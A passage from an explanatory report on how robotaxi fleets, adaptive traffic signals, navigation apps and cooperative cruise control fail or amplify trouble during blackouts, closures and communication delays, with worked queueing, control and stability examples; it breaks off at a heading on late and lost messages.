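Two days after the blackout, Waymo had not explained why its cars stood still for so long, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In a later blog post, the company attributed the delays to a backlog of confirmation requests. It had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet. Its managers gave the same account at a hearing in March 2026. They said that about 70 people were on duty at any time to help cars across the whole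 fleet, according to CBS News, though The Voice of San Francisco gives 70 as the size of the whole team. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout, or roughly 36 per assistant if all 70 were working.

CBS News instead attributed the stoppage to a 5G failure that cut the cars off from their base. Smith had speculated about the same cause before Waymo published its account. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection but that regulators had required one.

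Lost network coverage is a poor explanation for most of the stops, though it may have affected some cars. Waymo's filing doesn't mention it, and nearly all the cars resumed driving on their own, as they would after a late answer to a request. A car with no connection also cannot send a request, so a network outage alone would not produce a surge of requests.

Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon specialist, described the episode in Fortune (2025) as an "operational management failure". This is compatible with Waymo's account, since overload made the cars wait and poor management let the overload last so long. Waymo had known about dark signals since noon, and its own buildings had lost power by 3 pm. By comparing its request queue with the spread of the outage, Waymo could have reduced the number of cars before 5 pm.

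The car at the substation was in the firefighters' way more than two hours before requests surged, so overload does not explain its behavior. It may have failed to handle an emergency scene, as robotaxis sometimes do on ordinary days.

### How a backlog grows

A team of this size can quickly fall behind. The rates in this example are illustrative, since Waymo has not published its own. Seventy assistants who each take 30 seconds per request can clear 140 requests a minute. If 150 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and 300 cars are waiting after half an hour.

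A dark junction full of confused drivers probably takes longer to judge than an ordinary one. If each answer takes 45 seconds, the same assistants clear only 93 requests a minute. The backlog then grows by 57 a minute, almost six times as fast as before, even though requests arrive at the same rate.

These sums assume that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many cars are waiting. That is roughly true of a very large fleet, but a stationary car makes no new requests, so the backlog in a smaller fleet levels off. Let N be the number of cars, r the number of requests a minute from each car that is still driving, and c the number that the assistants can clear in a minute. Once the assistants are overloaded, the number of cars standing still settles at

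S = N − c/r

Suppose all 829 cars are driving at the start and together send 150 requests a minute, or about one per car every five and a half minutes. If each answer takes 45 seconds, S settles at about 313, so 38 percent of the cars are standing still at any moment. Each stop lasts about 3.4 minutes on average (313 ÷ 93), long enough to count as a stoppage in California's statistics. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the same fleet has just enough assistants to prevent a lasting backlog.

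Delays get worse when cars block one another. After seeing pictures of robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis, Smith suggested that the company might have to free particular cars before others. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car to go while the one in front is still waiting. If a quarter of the answers are wasted like this, useful capacity falls from 93 answers a minute to 70. Smith also suspects that companies in general have poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would.

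### The burden on emergency services

The blackout itself kept emergency workers busy. San Francisco's 911 operators received 3,978 calls, about 40 percent more than on an average day, and the fire department's calls rose by 58 percent, partly because people were trapped in lifts. The large majority of the 911 calls did not involve driverless cars, and SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of stalled robotaxis from those of the outage.

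But the city can document some of the disruption. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood compared such waits with a legal requirement of 30 seconds. Stalled Waymo cars also blocked public transport vehicles in at least seven incidents, delaying one by 41 minutes.

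A robotaxi in the wrong place takes up firefighters' time even when someone answers the phone, whereas a human driver would usually move after being told once. According to SFMTA, firefighters may first try to direct the car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it can release control so a firefighter can drive it away.

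The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, while the city's emergency operations centre was active. Dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor. Smaller incidents are routine. GSMinfo reports that San Francisco bus drivers have recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo cars. Futurism's *Beta Tested*, which also draws on Fast Company's reporting, notes that the city's transport controllers have spent an average of about 20 minutes on each call to Waymo about such incidents since 2024.

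At the March hearing, Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, said that first responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo's representatives accepted that moving its vehicles should not be the city's job and apologised for the poor communication. In the January filing, the company had argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its rulemaking, which is hard to reconcile with the delayed ambulance.

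### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan, in central China. Police confirmed the stoppage and gave a system malfunction as the preliminary cause. Suggestions that a cloud service failed are speculation, since the malfunction could equally have been a faulty software release or a broken link between the cars and their control centre. A record of when and where each car stopped would help narrow down the cause, because a cloud failure should stop cars across the city at nearly the same moment, while a software fault would more often stop them one at a time.

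Part of a robotaxi fleet can be stranded without any software fault. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars got stuck near the Presidio and Crissy Field in San Francisco, in traffic from crowds leaving a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of charge and had to wait for tow trucks. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, reports about a dozen stuck cars, while The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* gives a higher figure, so the scale is uncertain. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that one car drove over a lit firework and caught fire. Nobody reported injuries.

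The gridlock differs from the blackout in that a remote assistant cannot help a car with a flat battery. An electric robotaxi stuck in a jam keeps using power for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If its battery runs out, it lengthens the jam, which delays the tow truck and makes the cars behind it use more of their own charge. The dispatch software could have prevented much of this by sending only well-charged cars to the display, or by keeping cars out of the area until the crowds had gone. GSMinfo reports that San Francisco now uses digital boundaries, called geofences, to keep robotaxis away from large events.

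### Remedies

The easiest way to relieve an overloaded team is to send it fewer requests. Waymo has introduced a way to mark a region as blacked out, and Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at the company, said that cars there no longer need to send requests about dark traffic signals (Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the calculation above, answering 150 requests a minute at 45 seconds each takes 113 assistants. If the marking removed four in five requests, 23 would be enough.

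The marking works only if someone identifies the outage and the message reaches the cars. A rule stored in each car would still apply if the mobile network failed. For example, a car that asks for help and gets no answer within 30 seconds could cross slowly when the junction is clear, or turn out of the traffic lane and park. Riggs favours letting cars act on their own in this way. However, a car may have asked for help because its software misread the junction, and waiting 30 seconds doesn't correct that error. Parking is the safer default where there is room, and a rule against entering a junction without a clear way out would at least keep waiting cars from blocking the cross street.

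Suspending service early limits how many cars can get stuck, but someone has to decide when to do it. Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should help it decide sooner. The storm of 18 November 2026 partly tested this approach. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company followed the forecast, reduced its fleet in advance and paused service at about 11 am. Some cars still got stuck. Reducing the fleet probably prevented more cases, though nobody can tell how many.

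A suspension also takes time to work. When Waymo suspended service in December 2025, it let passengers finish their trips, which was reasonable for the riders but kept cars on the road. The company needs somewhere to put hundreds of cars at short notice, when its depots may have lost power. Agreeing on parking places with the city beforehand would help more than ordering every car back to its depot through the same traffic jam.

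Staggered updates, which send a new release to a few cars before the rest, catch common software faults but often miss rare ones. Suppose a company tries a release on 40 of its 4,000 cars for a full day, and the release has a fault that appears once in 10,000 hours of driving. The trial has only about a 9 percent chance of revealing the fault, but the full fleet would run into it about every two and a half hours. A longer trial would find more faults but would delay urgent corrections for the other cars. Staggering would not have prevented the December stoppage, because the confirmation checks had worked as intended during smaller outages and only a large one exposed the problem.

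Spare staff help with any surge in requests. Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor, told Reuters that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Waymo has promised to expand its staff, but it declined to tell supervisors the ratio of assistants to cars or when the extra capacity would be ready. People at the hearing also discussed paying workers from companies such as DoorDash, a food delivery service, to help stalled cars on the spot. More assistants would answer more requests, but they would not necessarily make better decisions under pressure, and they could not help cars they could not contact.

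Clearing the roads after a mass stoppage requires a plan for the whole fleet. Someone has to know which cars are blocking hospitals, fire stations and bus routes, which have passengers inside, and which must move before others can. SFMTA has asked state regulators to make companies write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, test them in exercises with the city, and share data on how many stoppages occur, where they happen and how long they last. The request is reasonable because a plan that works for 800 cars may fail for 3,000, and the city cannot check a plan without data on the last failure.

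Koopman told Reuters that, after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power and mobile service at the same time, damage roads, and start fires while people are trying to leave. Remote assistance, depots and towing crews might all be unavailable within the same hour, and the cars would then have to rely on their onboard rules alone.

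## When do optimised signals and routes make a disruption worse?

Stalled robotaxis, floods and closed lanes push traffic onto other streets. Adaptive signals and navigation apps usually save time, but they can make these disruptions worse if they rely on false or old readings. Signals can also do so if each junction clears its own queue by sending cars into a street with no room for them, and apps can jam a detour by recommending it to everyone at once.

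### How adaptive signals work

A phase is a set of movements through a junction that get a green light together. A fixed-time signal runs through its phases on a schedule that engineers worked out from past traffic counts. An adaptive signal changes the schedule as detector readings come in.

SCOOT, a British system from 1979, adjusts three traffic signal settings in small steps. The cycle is the time a signal takes to run through all its phases, and the split is the share of green time each phase gets. The offset is the delay between green starting at one junction and at the next, which can let a group of cars pass several lights without stopping. Small steps limit the harm from one bad reading, but they also slow the response to a sudden closure. If a system moved four seconds of green in each 90-second cycle, it would take about 12 minutes to move 30 seconds of green.

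Engineers in Sydney developed SCATS, which now runs at more than 63,000 junctions. A regional computer sets targets for a group of junctions, while the controller at each junction extends, shortens or skips phases as cars arrive. If a junction loses its link to the regional computer, its controller keeps operating independently.

Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* that the computing load of central coordination grows with the network, and that one central failure can disrupt coordination across much of a city. SURTRAC, from Carnegie Mellon University, avoids these problems by having each junction compute its own schedule, second by second. Each junction then sends its expected outflow to the next junctions downstream, so they can plan for cars that have not yet reached their detectors.

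Reinforcement learning replaces the engineers' rules with a policy that software learns by trial and error, nearly always in simulation. The state is what the controller can measure, such as the queue in each lane and the current phase. The action is the choice of the next phase, and the reward is a score, often the total waiting time with a minus sign. The software learns to choose actions that maximise the expected value of

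r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward t steps ahead and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.95, a delay ten steps away counts for about 60 percent as much as a delay now.

### A max-pressure decision

Max-pressure control needs neither a central computer nor a forecast. Engineers first used it to schedule messages in radio networks. At each step, a junction compares the queue on each approach with the queue in the street ahead. For cars moving from street l to street m, the weight is

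w(l,m) = z(l,m) − Σ r(m,p) z(m,p)

z(l,m) is the number of cars waiting to go from street l to street m, z(m,p) is the number waiting to go from street m to each onward street p, and r(m,p) is the share of cars on street m that normally go to p. The controller multiplies each movement's weight by the rate at which its cars can cross on green, adds up the results for each phase, and gives green to the phase with the highest total.

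Suppose phase A has 20 cars waiting and 18 in the street ahead, while phase B has 10 waiting and 1 ahead. Cars cross at the same rate in both phases, and each street ahead has one exit. The pressure is 20 − 18 = 2 for A and 10 − 1 = 9 for B.

A longest-queue rule gives the green to A. If the street ahead of A holds 20 cars and does not clear during the green, only two cars can enter it. Any others that move off will stop inside the junction and block the cross traffic. Max-pressure gives the green to B, and all ten of its cars can get through.

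Max-pressure is also mathematically guaranteed to keep average queues from growing without limit if any timing plan could do so, and it does not need to know demand in advance. A major closure can cut the network's capacity below demand. The guarantee then no longer applies, because no signal plan can stop the queues from growing.

### When queues block other junctions

The guarantee also assumes that a street can hold any number of cars. Gregoire, Qian and colleagues showed in *Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control* (2013) that when streets have limited capacity, as real ones do, the method can waste green time and spread congestion. Suppose 30 cars are waiting for a street that is already full with 12, while another phase has 15 cars waiting for an empty street. The pressures are 18 (30 − 12) and 15 (15 − 0), so the controller gives green to the first phase even though its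 cars cannot move.

Dividing each queue by the number of cars its street can hold corrects this choice. If both approaches can hold 40 cars, the first phase scores 30/40 − 12/12 = −0.25 and the second scores 15/40 = 0.375. But this division favours short streets in light traffic, because a single car fills more of a short street than of a long one. Gregoire and colleagues therefore used a curve that treats all streets alike when they are nearly empty and raises the pressure steeply as they fill.

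Spillback, in which a queue grows back through the junction behind it, can overwhelm a road that has enough capacity on average. *Analyzing a Tandem Fluid Queueing Model with Stochastic Capacity and Spillback* (2019) gives the example of a road that forks into two branches. Each branch receives 0.8 units of traffic, less than its average capacity. But half the time, a queue spills back to the fork and cuts the total outflow to 1 unit while 1.6 units keep arriving. Cars bound for the clear branch are stuck behind cars bound for the blocked one, and the queue before the fork grows without limit.

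A closure also changes the shares of cars that turn or go straight on, which max-pressure assumes are fixed. For example, 20 cars may be waiting to enter a street where 2 cars are queuing to go straight on and 30 to turn. If 90 percent of cars normally go straight on, the controller calculates a pressure of 20 − (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30) = 15.2. If a flood closes the road straight ahead, every car has to turn, and the correct pressure is 20 − 30 = −10. A controller that still uses the old shares will keep sending cars towards the jam.

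One remedy is to hold cars back outside a congested district, where they block fewer junctions. Al Asif and colleagues describe a version of max-pressure that gives inbound traffic lower priority once density in a protected district passes a critical level. Engineers must draw the district's boundary in advance, so the method may not help if an accident causes a jam elsewhere.

Adding more adaptive junctions does not always help. Al Asif and colleagues cite a simulation of a real network in which max-pressure control at eight carefully chosen junctions cut total travel time by 10.4 percent. Control at 20 junctions gave the best result, a cut of 11.35 percent, while control at all 33 cut travel time by only 8.2 percent.

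### Broken detectors

If the detector in the street ahead of phase A fails and reports no cars, the pressure of A in the first example rises from 2 to 20, and max-pressure produces the same error as the longest-queue rule. If the detector on an approach fails, the cars waiting there add nothing to the pressure and may never get a green light. Many controllers prevent this by giving every phase a minimum green time in each cycle.

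Zhu and Tan (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control*, simulated detectors that missed some cars. Ordinary queue-based max-pressure control performed much worse as the share of missed cars rose, while the number of affected lanes mattered far less. Their controller, which also uses data sent by connected cars, was much less sensitive to missed cars. It would lose that advantage if the same power cut disabled both the detectors and the mobile network.

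Software can also estimate the missing readings. *MDRC* (2026) describes a test on morning-peak data from real roadside detectors. The researchers switched off half the channels and reconstructed them from the rest. They also connected the software to real sensors and a commercial signal controller, and a roadside computer checked each recommended phase against the timing rules before passing it on. Connecting them showed that the equipment can work together, but not that traffic would flow better after a real failure. Reconstruction also relies on the usual relationship between neighbouring lanes, which a closure can disrupt.

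### Incidents and unfamiliar demand

In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) blocked random lanes in simulated networks and compared learned controllers with simpler ones. Simulated drivers slowed near the blockage, and some changed route after learning of it from apps, radio or road signs, or seeing it themselves. The table gives average travel times in seconds during the training runs, first without incidents and then with them, for four of the five networks. IDQN trains each junction separately, while FMA2C adds regional managers that coordinate the junctions. Greedy is a simple rule without learning.

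| Controller | Artificial grid | Cologne corridor | Cologne region | Ingolstadt region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 205 → 214 | 76 → 117 | 115 → 129 | 295 → 309 |
| Max-pressure | 160 → 182 | 129 → 190 | 92 → 108 | 551 → 551 |
| Greedy | 145 → 161 | 135 → 158 | 85 → 93 | 302 → 334 |
| IDQN | 146 → 192 | 92 → 150 | 86 → 102 | 243 → 263 |
| FMA2C | 216 → 234 | 88 → 127 | 98 → 109 | 253 → 282 |

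Incidents added more seconds to trips under IDQN than under fixed timing in all four networks. IDQN was still faster than fixed timing in three of them, so a learned controller can lose much of its advantage in a disruption and remain the better choice. In the fourth, the Cologne corridor, fixed timing beat every adaptive controller with and without incidents. Max-pressure did worst in the Ingolstadt region, where trips took almost twice as long as under fixed timing even on ordinary days, so its theoretical guarantee is of little use in a network that doesn't meet its assumptions.

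The results are worse when the controller has not been trained on incidents. Nguyen and colleagues trained IDQN on normal traffic in the artificial grid and then introduced incidents. Average travel time rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400. The controller partly recovered as it kept learning, but its performance remained erratic. On a real street, drivers would face these delays while the controller learned.

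Controllers trained on normal traffic often handled incidents better than those whose training included incidents. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the latter had adapted too closely to the particular blockages in their training.

Varied training has worked better for changes in demand than for blocked lanes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found that a learned controller cut delays at one simulated junction by 11 to 31 percent compared with a well-tuned signal that responds to arriving cars. A version trained on several patterns of origins and destinations still outperformed that signal under very different demand. These results are compatible because a blocked lane changes how the network works, while a new mix of trips leaves the roads intact.

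### From simulation to the street

Even on ordinary days, learned controllers face differences between the simulator and the street. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) trained two kinds of controller in one simulated environment and moved them to another that stood in for the real world. The study varied one factor at a time across 33 settings and ten networks in the United States, Germany and China, and tested 18 methods of reducing the resulting loss of performance.

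Every type of change made the controllers perform worse. Delays of 20 to 60 seconds between a decision and the change of lights caused the largest losses. These losses were among the easiest to reduce, because software could predict the traffic at the moment the lights would change. Detector failures caused smaller losses, but the proposed remedies often reduced performance further. Performance generally fell most in congested networks, so the controllers may do especially badly during disruptions that cause congestion.

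The whole test took place in simulators and covered only vehicles, with no pedestrians or lane closures. The main results come from single runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. Al Rafi and colleagues did at least match the two environments before introducing any changes. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) used hourly counts and the layout from a real junction in Kuwait, but left many driver settings at the simulator's defaults and did not compare its simulated queues with real ones.

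### People the objective leaves out

A controller that counts vehicles gives a full bus the same weight as a car with one person in it. If ten cars carrying 13 people are waiting on one approach and a bus carrying 50 is waiting on another, the controller gives the cars ten times the weight of the bus, even though the bus carries almost four times as many people. It may not count pedestrians at all. SCATS records the first press of a crossing button but generally neither counts the people who arrive afterwards nor calculates how long they wait.

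These omissions matter more in a disruption, when long car queues can take green time from everyone else. An ambulance adds only one vehicle to a queue, so cities usually give emergency vehicles a separate override. Al Asif and colleagues note that there has been little research on emergency vehicles under max-pressure control. Even with a green light from the override, an ambulance can be blocked if the signals have already filled the street with cars.

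Goals left out of training are hard to add later. Al Rafi and colleagues scored their controllers on new mixes of efficiency, emissions, safety and fairness, and the controllers always did worse than ones trained for those mixes. Of the three remedies they tried, only estimating the new weight of each goal improved the results.

### Braess's paradox

Navigation apps can slow traffic even when their information is perfect. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can slow everyone down if each driver picks the fastest route.

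Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city by one of two routes. The northern route starts with a narrow road that takes N/100 minutes when N drivers use it, followed by a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the city opens a link between the midpoints of the two routes that takes no time to cross. A driver can use the northern narrow road, cross the link and finish on the southern narrow road. The first driver to try this needs only about 40 minutes, so others follow. Once all 4,000 do it, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80, which is 15 more than before the link opened. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because either original route would now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

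In this example, the link helps drivers if there are fewer than 3,000 of them, harms them if there are between 3,000 and 9,000, and goes unused above 9,000. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) describes the same pattern for a broad class of networks, in which drivers ignore the new road once traffic passes a certain density. An app can have the same effect as the new link by directing thousands of drivers to a shortcut that only residents used before.

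Zhuang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The Braess's Paradox in Dynamic Traffic*, reproduced the effect in a simulation of individual cars on a small grid with stop signs. An added path did not increase the flow through the network, and reduced it when the path was more attractive. Evidence from real cities is weaker. *TraSculptor* (2025), a paper on planning software, mentions in passing that the paradox has occurred in Seoul, New York and Stuttgart. Traffic may also improve after a road closes because people travel at other times or take a train, so a faster trip does not prove that Braess's mechanism was the cause.

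### Swings between routes

Outdated information can also make traffic swing between routes. Suppose a motorway closes and an app shows one of two detours as faster, so most drivers take it. By the time the app registers the queue there, too many cars are already on their way. It then recommends the second detour, which fills up in the same way. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* describes such swings in a simulation, where rerouting a smaller share of trips at each step reduced them.

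Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, worked out when the swings grow. In their model of two identical roads, the number of cars Nᵢ on road i follows

dNᵢ/dt = inflowᵢ(t − τ) − outflowᵢ(t)

Drivers choose between two roads using travel times that are out of date by a delay τ, but they leave each road at a rate set by current traffic. If the delay is short, the swings in traffic between the roads die away. Beyond a critical delay, the swings grow until one road jams. Drivers then switch to the other road and jam that too, even though the two roads together could have carried all the traffic.

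The critical delay depends on how full the roads are. At 85 percent of the roads' joint capacity, the model's equations give a critical delay of about 5.5 times the travel time on an empty road, or 55 minutes for a ten-minute detour. A navigation app's delay should be much shorter than that. As traffic approaches full capacity, the critical delay falls towards 1.6 times the empty travel time, or about 16 minutes for the same detour. Detours are therefore most vulnerable during a closure, when they are nearly full. The exact values depend on the model's assumption about how strongly drivers respond to a difference in travel time.

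Other models give similar results. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) simulated a main road and a slower bypass, and swings always developed once congestion led drivers to take the bypass based on reported travel times. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, also found swings and proposed making drivers react more slowly to congestion. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) modelled traffic in which only some drivers use an app, to study how its advice can make the network less efficient.

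Krall and colleagues found that giving drivers travel times averaged over a longer period, or withholding the information from some drivers, can prevent the swings. But averaging makes things worse if the original information was nearly up to date. An app or a robotaxi fleet would do better to divide its cars between the detours. One company can do that for its own cars, but competing apps could still all choose the same street.

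The evidence for these swings comes from models and simulations, along with some highway sensor data in Bianchin and Pasqualetti's work. It is unclear how often they occur during real closures and evacuations. To find out, researchers would need to compare the advice an app gave with the routes its users then took, and navigation companies hold most of those records.

Adaptive signals could strengthen or weaken the swings. After the burst water main, for example, the longer green on the parallel avenue would shorten the trip, so the apps would send more drivers there. The extra green helps while the avenue has room, but it can draw in more cars than the next junction can handle.

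### Results from real streets

Adaptive signals generally save time in field trials. In evaluations, SCOOT performed about 15 percent better than fixed timing. SURTRAC's developers reported that travel times fell by more than 25 percent on average and waiting times by 40 percent at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. The size of these gains depends partly on how outdated the previous timings were.

Al Asif and colleagues describe three smaller trials of max-pressure and related methods. One at a junction in Jerusalem cut travel time by about 4 percent compared with the earlier fixed timing. In another, at seven junctions in India and Indonesia, the largest reductions in delay on any approach were 12 to 30 percent. At a T-junction in Nesher, Israel, queues were shorter than under the existing signal, which was harder to improve on because it already responded to arriving cars. Large and long field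 trials remain scarce.

Al Asif and colleagues give no separate results from these trials for days with crashes, closures or power cuts. Short trials are unlikely to include many such days. If a serious disruption affects a junction on five days a year, a ten-day trial has about a 13 percent chance of including at least one of them.

Even a longer trial can obscure the problem if its results are reported only as an average. Suppose a controller cuts travel time by 10 percent on 355 days of the year and raises it by 60 percent on the other ten. The average saving is about 8 percent, and a city that sees only that figure has no reason to prepare a different signal plan for those ten days.

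## What happens when messages between vehicles and controllers are late, lost or false?

Navigation apps can make traffic swing between two detours because their travel times are minutes out of date. In a line of cars that follow one another automatically, a delay of less than a second can cause similar swings, as each car overcorrects and passes a larger disturbance to the car behind. Messages can also get lost, or arrive on time with false contents.

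### How delay makes a controller unstable

Suppose the car ahead suddenly slows by 4 m/s. Once a second, the controller of the car behind changes that car's speed by the full measured difference between the two cars' speeds. If the readings are up to date, the speeds match after one second.

If the readings are two seconds old, the controller reacts late and then keeps braking after the speeds match. The speed difference each second is 4, 4, 4, 0, −4, −8, −8, −4, 4 and 12 m/s, where a minus sign means the car behind is slower. The swings keep growing, although the control rule has not changed.

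A gentler rule can restore stability. If the controller corrects only a quarter of the measured difference each second, the sequence becomes 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.25, and the small swings that follow die away. But the car now takes several seconds to match the speed of the car ahead, so it needs more room in front. (A person who steers a vehicle remotely over delayed video faces the same choice between overcorrecting and reacting slowly.)

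### String stability

A car can settle down behind its leader and still pass on a larger disturbance than it received. Engineers describe this with the gain, which is the size of the disturbance in one car divided by its size in the car ahead. The gain depends on the frequency ω, or how quickly the speed goes up and down. A line of cars is string stable if

|H(jω)| ≤ 1 for every ω

where |H(jω)| is the gain at frequency ω. With a gain of 1.1, a disturbance is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as large after ten cars. With a gain of 0.9, it shrinks to about a third of its original size.

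The condition must hold at every frequency because real braking mixes slow and fast changes, and a line of cars may damp one while amplifying the other. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* that a commercial system could damp some disturbances in a line of moderate length even though it was string unstable.

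### The shortest stable gap

Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the car ahead, usually with radar, and adjusts the speed to maintain a gap. Most systems use a constant time gap, so the distance grows with speed. If d is the distance at standstill, v the speed and h the time gap, the target distance is d + hv. A simple controller commands the acceleration

u = kᵥ(v_ahead − v) + kₚ(distance − d − hv)

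The constants kᵥ and kₚ set how strongly the vehicle responds to a difference in speed and an error in distance, respectively. The actuator lag τ is the time the engine and brakes take to carry out the command.

Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway*, derive the shortest time gap from two conditions. The response must be strong enough to keep slow disturbances from growing, which requires h(2kᵥ + hkₚ) ≥ 2. It must also be gentle enough to allow for the lag, which they ensure by requiring kᵥ + hkₚ ≤ 1/(2τ). Under this limit, 2kᵥ + hkₚ is always less than 1/τ, so both conditions can hold only if

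h > 2τ

With a lag of 0.5 seconds, the time gap must be more than one second. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a one-second gap is 25 metres plus the standstill distance.

Radio allows a shorter gap because the car ahead can report its acceleration directly. The car behind can start braking before its radar has measured a clear change in speed. If the controller adds kₐ times the reported acceleration to its command, with kₐ between 0 and 1, the limit becomes

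h > 2τ/(1 + kₐ)

With kₐ = 0.5 and the same lag, the limit falls to 0.67 seconds, or about 17 metres at 25 m/s. This assumes that messages arrive instantly. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) cites other limits that add the radio delay to the actuator lag, so late messages reduce the benefit.

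If the radio fails, the one-second limit applies again while the cars are still too close together. Suppose ten cars follow a leader at 25 m/s with time gaps of 0.7 seconds. Each gap has to grow by at least 7.5 metres, so the last car must fall back at least 75 metres relative to the leader. That takes at least 15 seconds if it drives 5 m/s slower than the leader on average. Until the gaps are wide enough, the line may amplify any braking. The cars therefore have to start widening their gaps at once, without braking so hard that they create a new disturbance.

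### Commercial cruise control on the road

Adaptive cruise control in production cars has repeatedly failed the string-stability test. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving with seven 2018 models from two manufacturers and fitted a mathematical model to each car at its shortest and longest gap settings. All seven were string unstable at both settings.

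They then put seven identical cars behind a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one in front, and the last fell below 25 mph, at which point its cruise control switched off and the driver took over. The slowdown grew from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23 percent per car. The simulation, using the fitted model, had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph.

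Delay was only one of the causes. The delay in the sensor readings was between 0.15 and 0.99 seconds in the fitted models, but the models would amplify slow disturbances even with no delay, because they respond too weakly to the car ahead. To avoid this, the quantity h(2kᵥ + hkₚ) has to reach 2, and it was only about 0.3 to 0.9 in all 14 combinations of car and setting. This fits the explanation in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, a review in which Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) conclude that manufacturers have put comfort and smooth driving ahead of stability.

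Tests on public roads have produced similar results. Knoop, Wang and colleagues drove seven cars with Level 2 automation in a line for almost 500 km. Korbmacher and colleagues report that lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable, with a risk of collision when speeds fluctuated. They also describe a Swedish track test of five cars from four manufacturers, in which the cruise control took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react.

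Whether people do better is less certain. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, report that a line of 25 cars with human drivers damped small disturbances, while a simulated line with cruise control turned them into stop-and-go waves. But Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which 22 human drivers on a circular track created a jam without any obstacle. In a later experiment, one car with automatic control and a large time gap greatly reduced such waves among 21 cars. Automation can therefore calm traffic if engineers design it to do so, but the systems that Gunter and colleagues tested did not.

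### Platoons linked by radio

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another closely under automatic control, often with radio links. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a 2010 test in which radio cut the time gap between vehicles from 1.1–2.2 seconds to 0.6 seconds. In a 2014 comparison of four cars, the line was string stable, meaning that changes in speed did not grow as they passed from car to car, only when the cars used radio. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2023) tested cruise control with and without radio for 20 days on public roads between Venlo and the port of Rotterdam. Both versions kept speeds and gaps steadier than human drivers did, and there were no near incidents.

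Massow and colleagues tried much smaller gaps at a former Berlin airport. A production car fitted with a new controller and a radio followed another car at a distance of 2.95 metres, from a standstill to about 30 km/h. Such short gaps would let more cars through a crowded junction on each green light. But when each car keeps a constant distance and receives radio data only from the car ahead, disturbances grow along the line. The follower's peak acceleration command exceeded the leader's by 3.1 to 7.6 percent, depending on the controller settings.

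The researchers therefore proposed limiting the length of the platoon. If the leader accelerates at 2 m/s² and no car may exceed 3.3 m/s², their formula allows 7 to 17 cars. With a different lead car, the follower's excess acceleration rose to 10–16 percent, which would allow only 4 to 6 cars by the same formula. All these limits are extrapolated from a single follower. In emergency-braking tests, the researchers left a larger gap between the cars and did not brake as hard as the cars could. They left compensation for lost messages to future work, although a car three metres behind another has little time to recover from a lost message.

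### Handling late and lost messages

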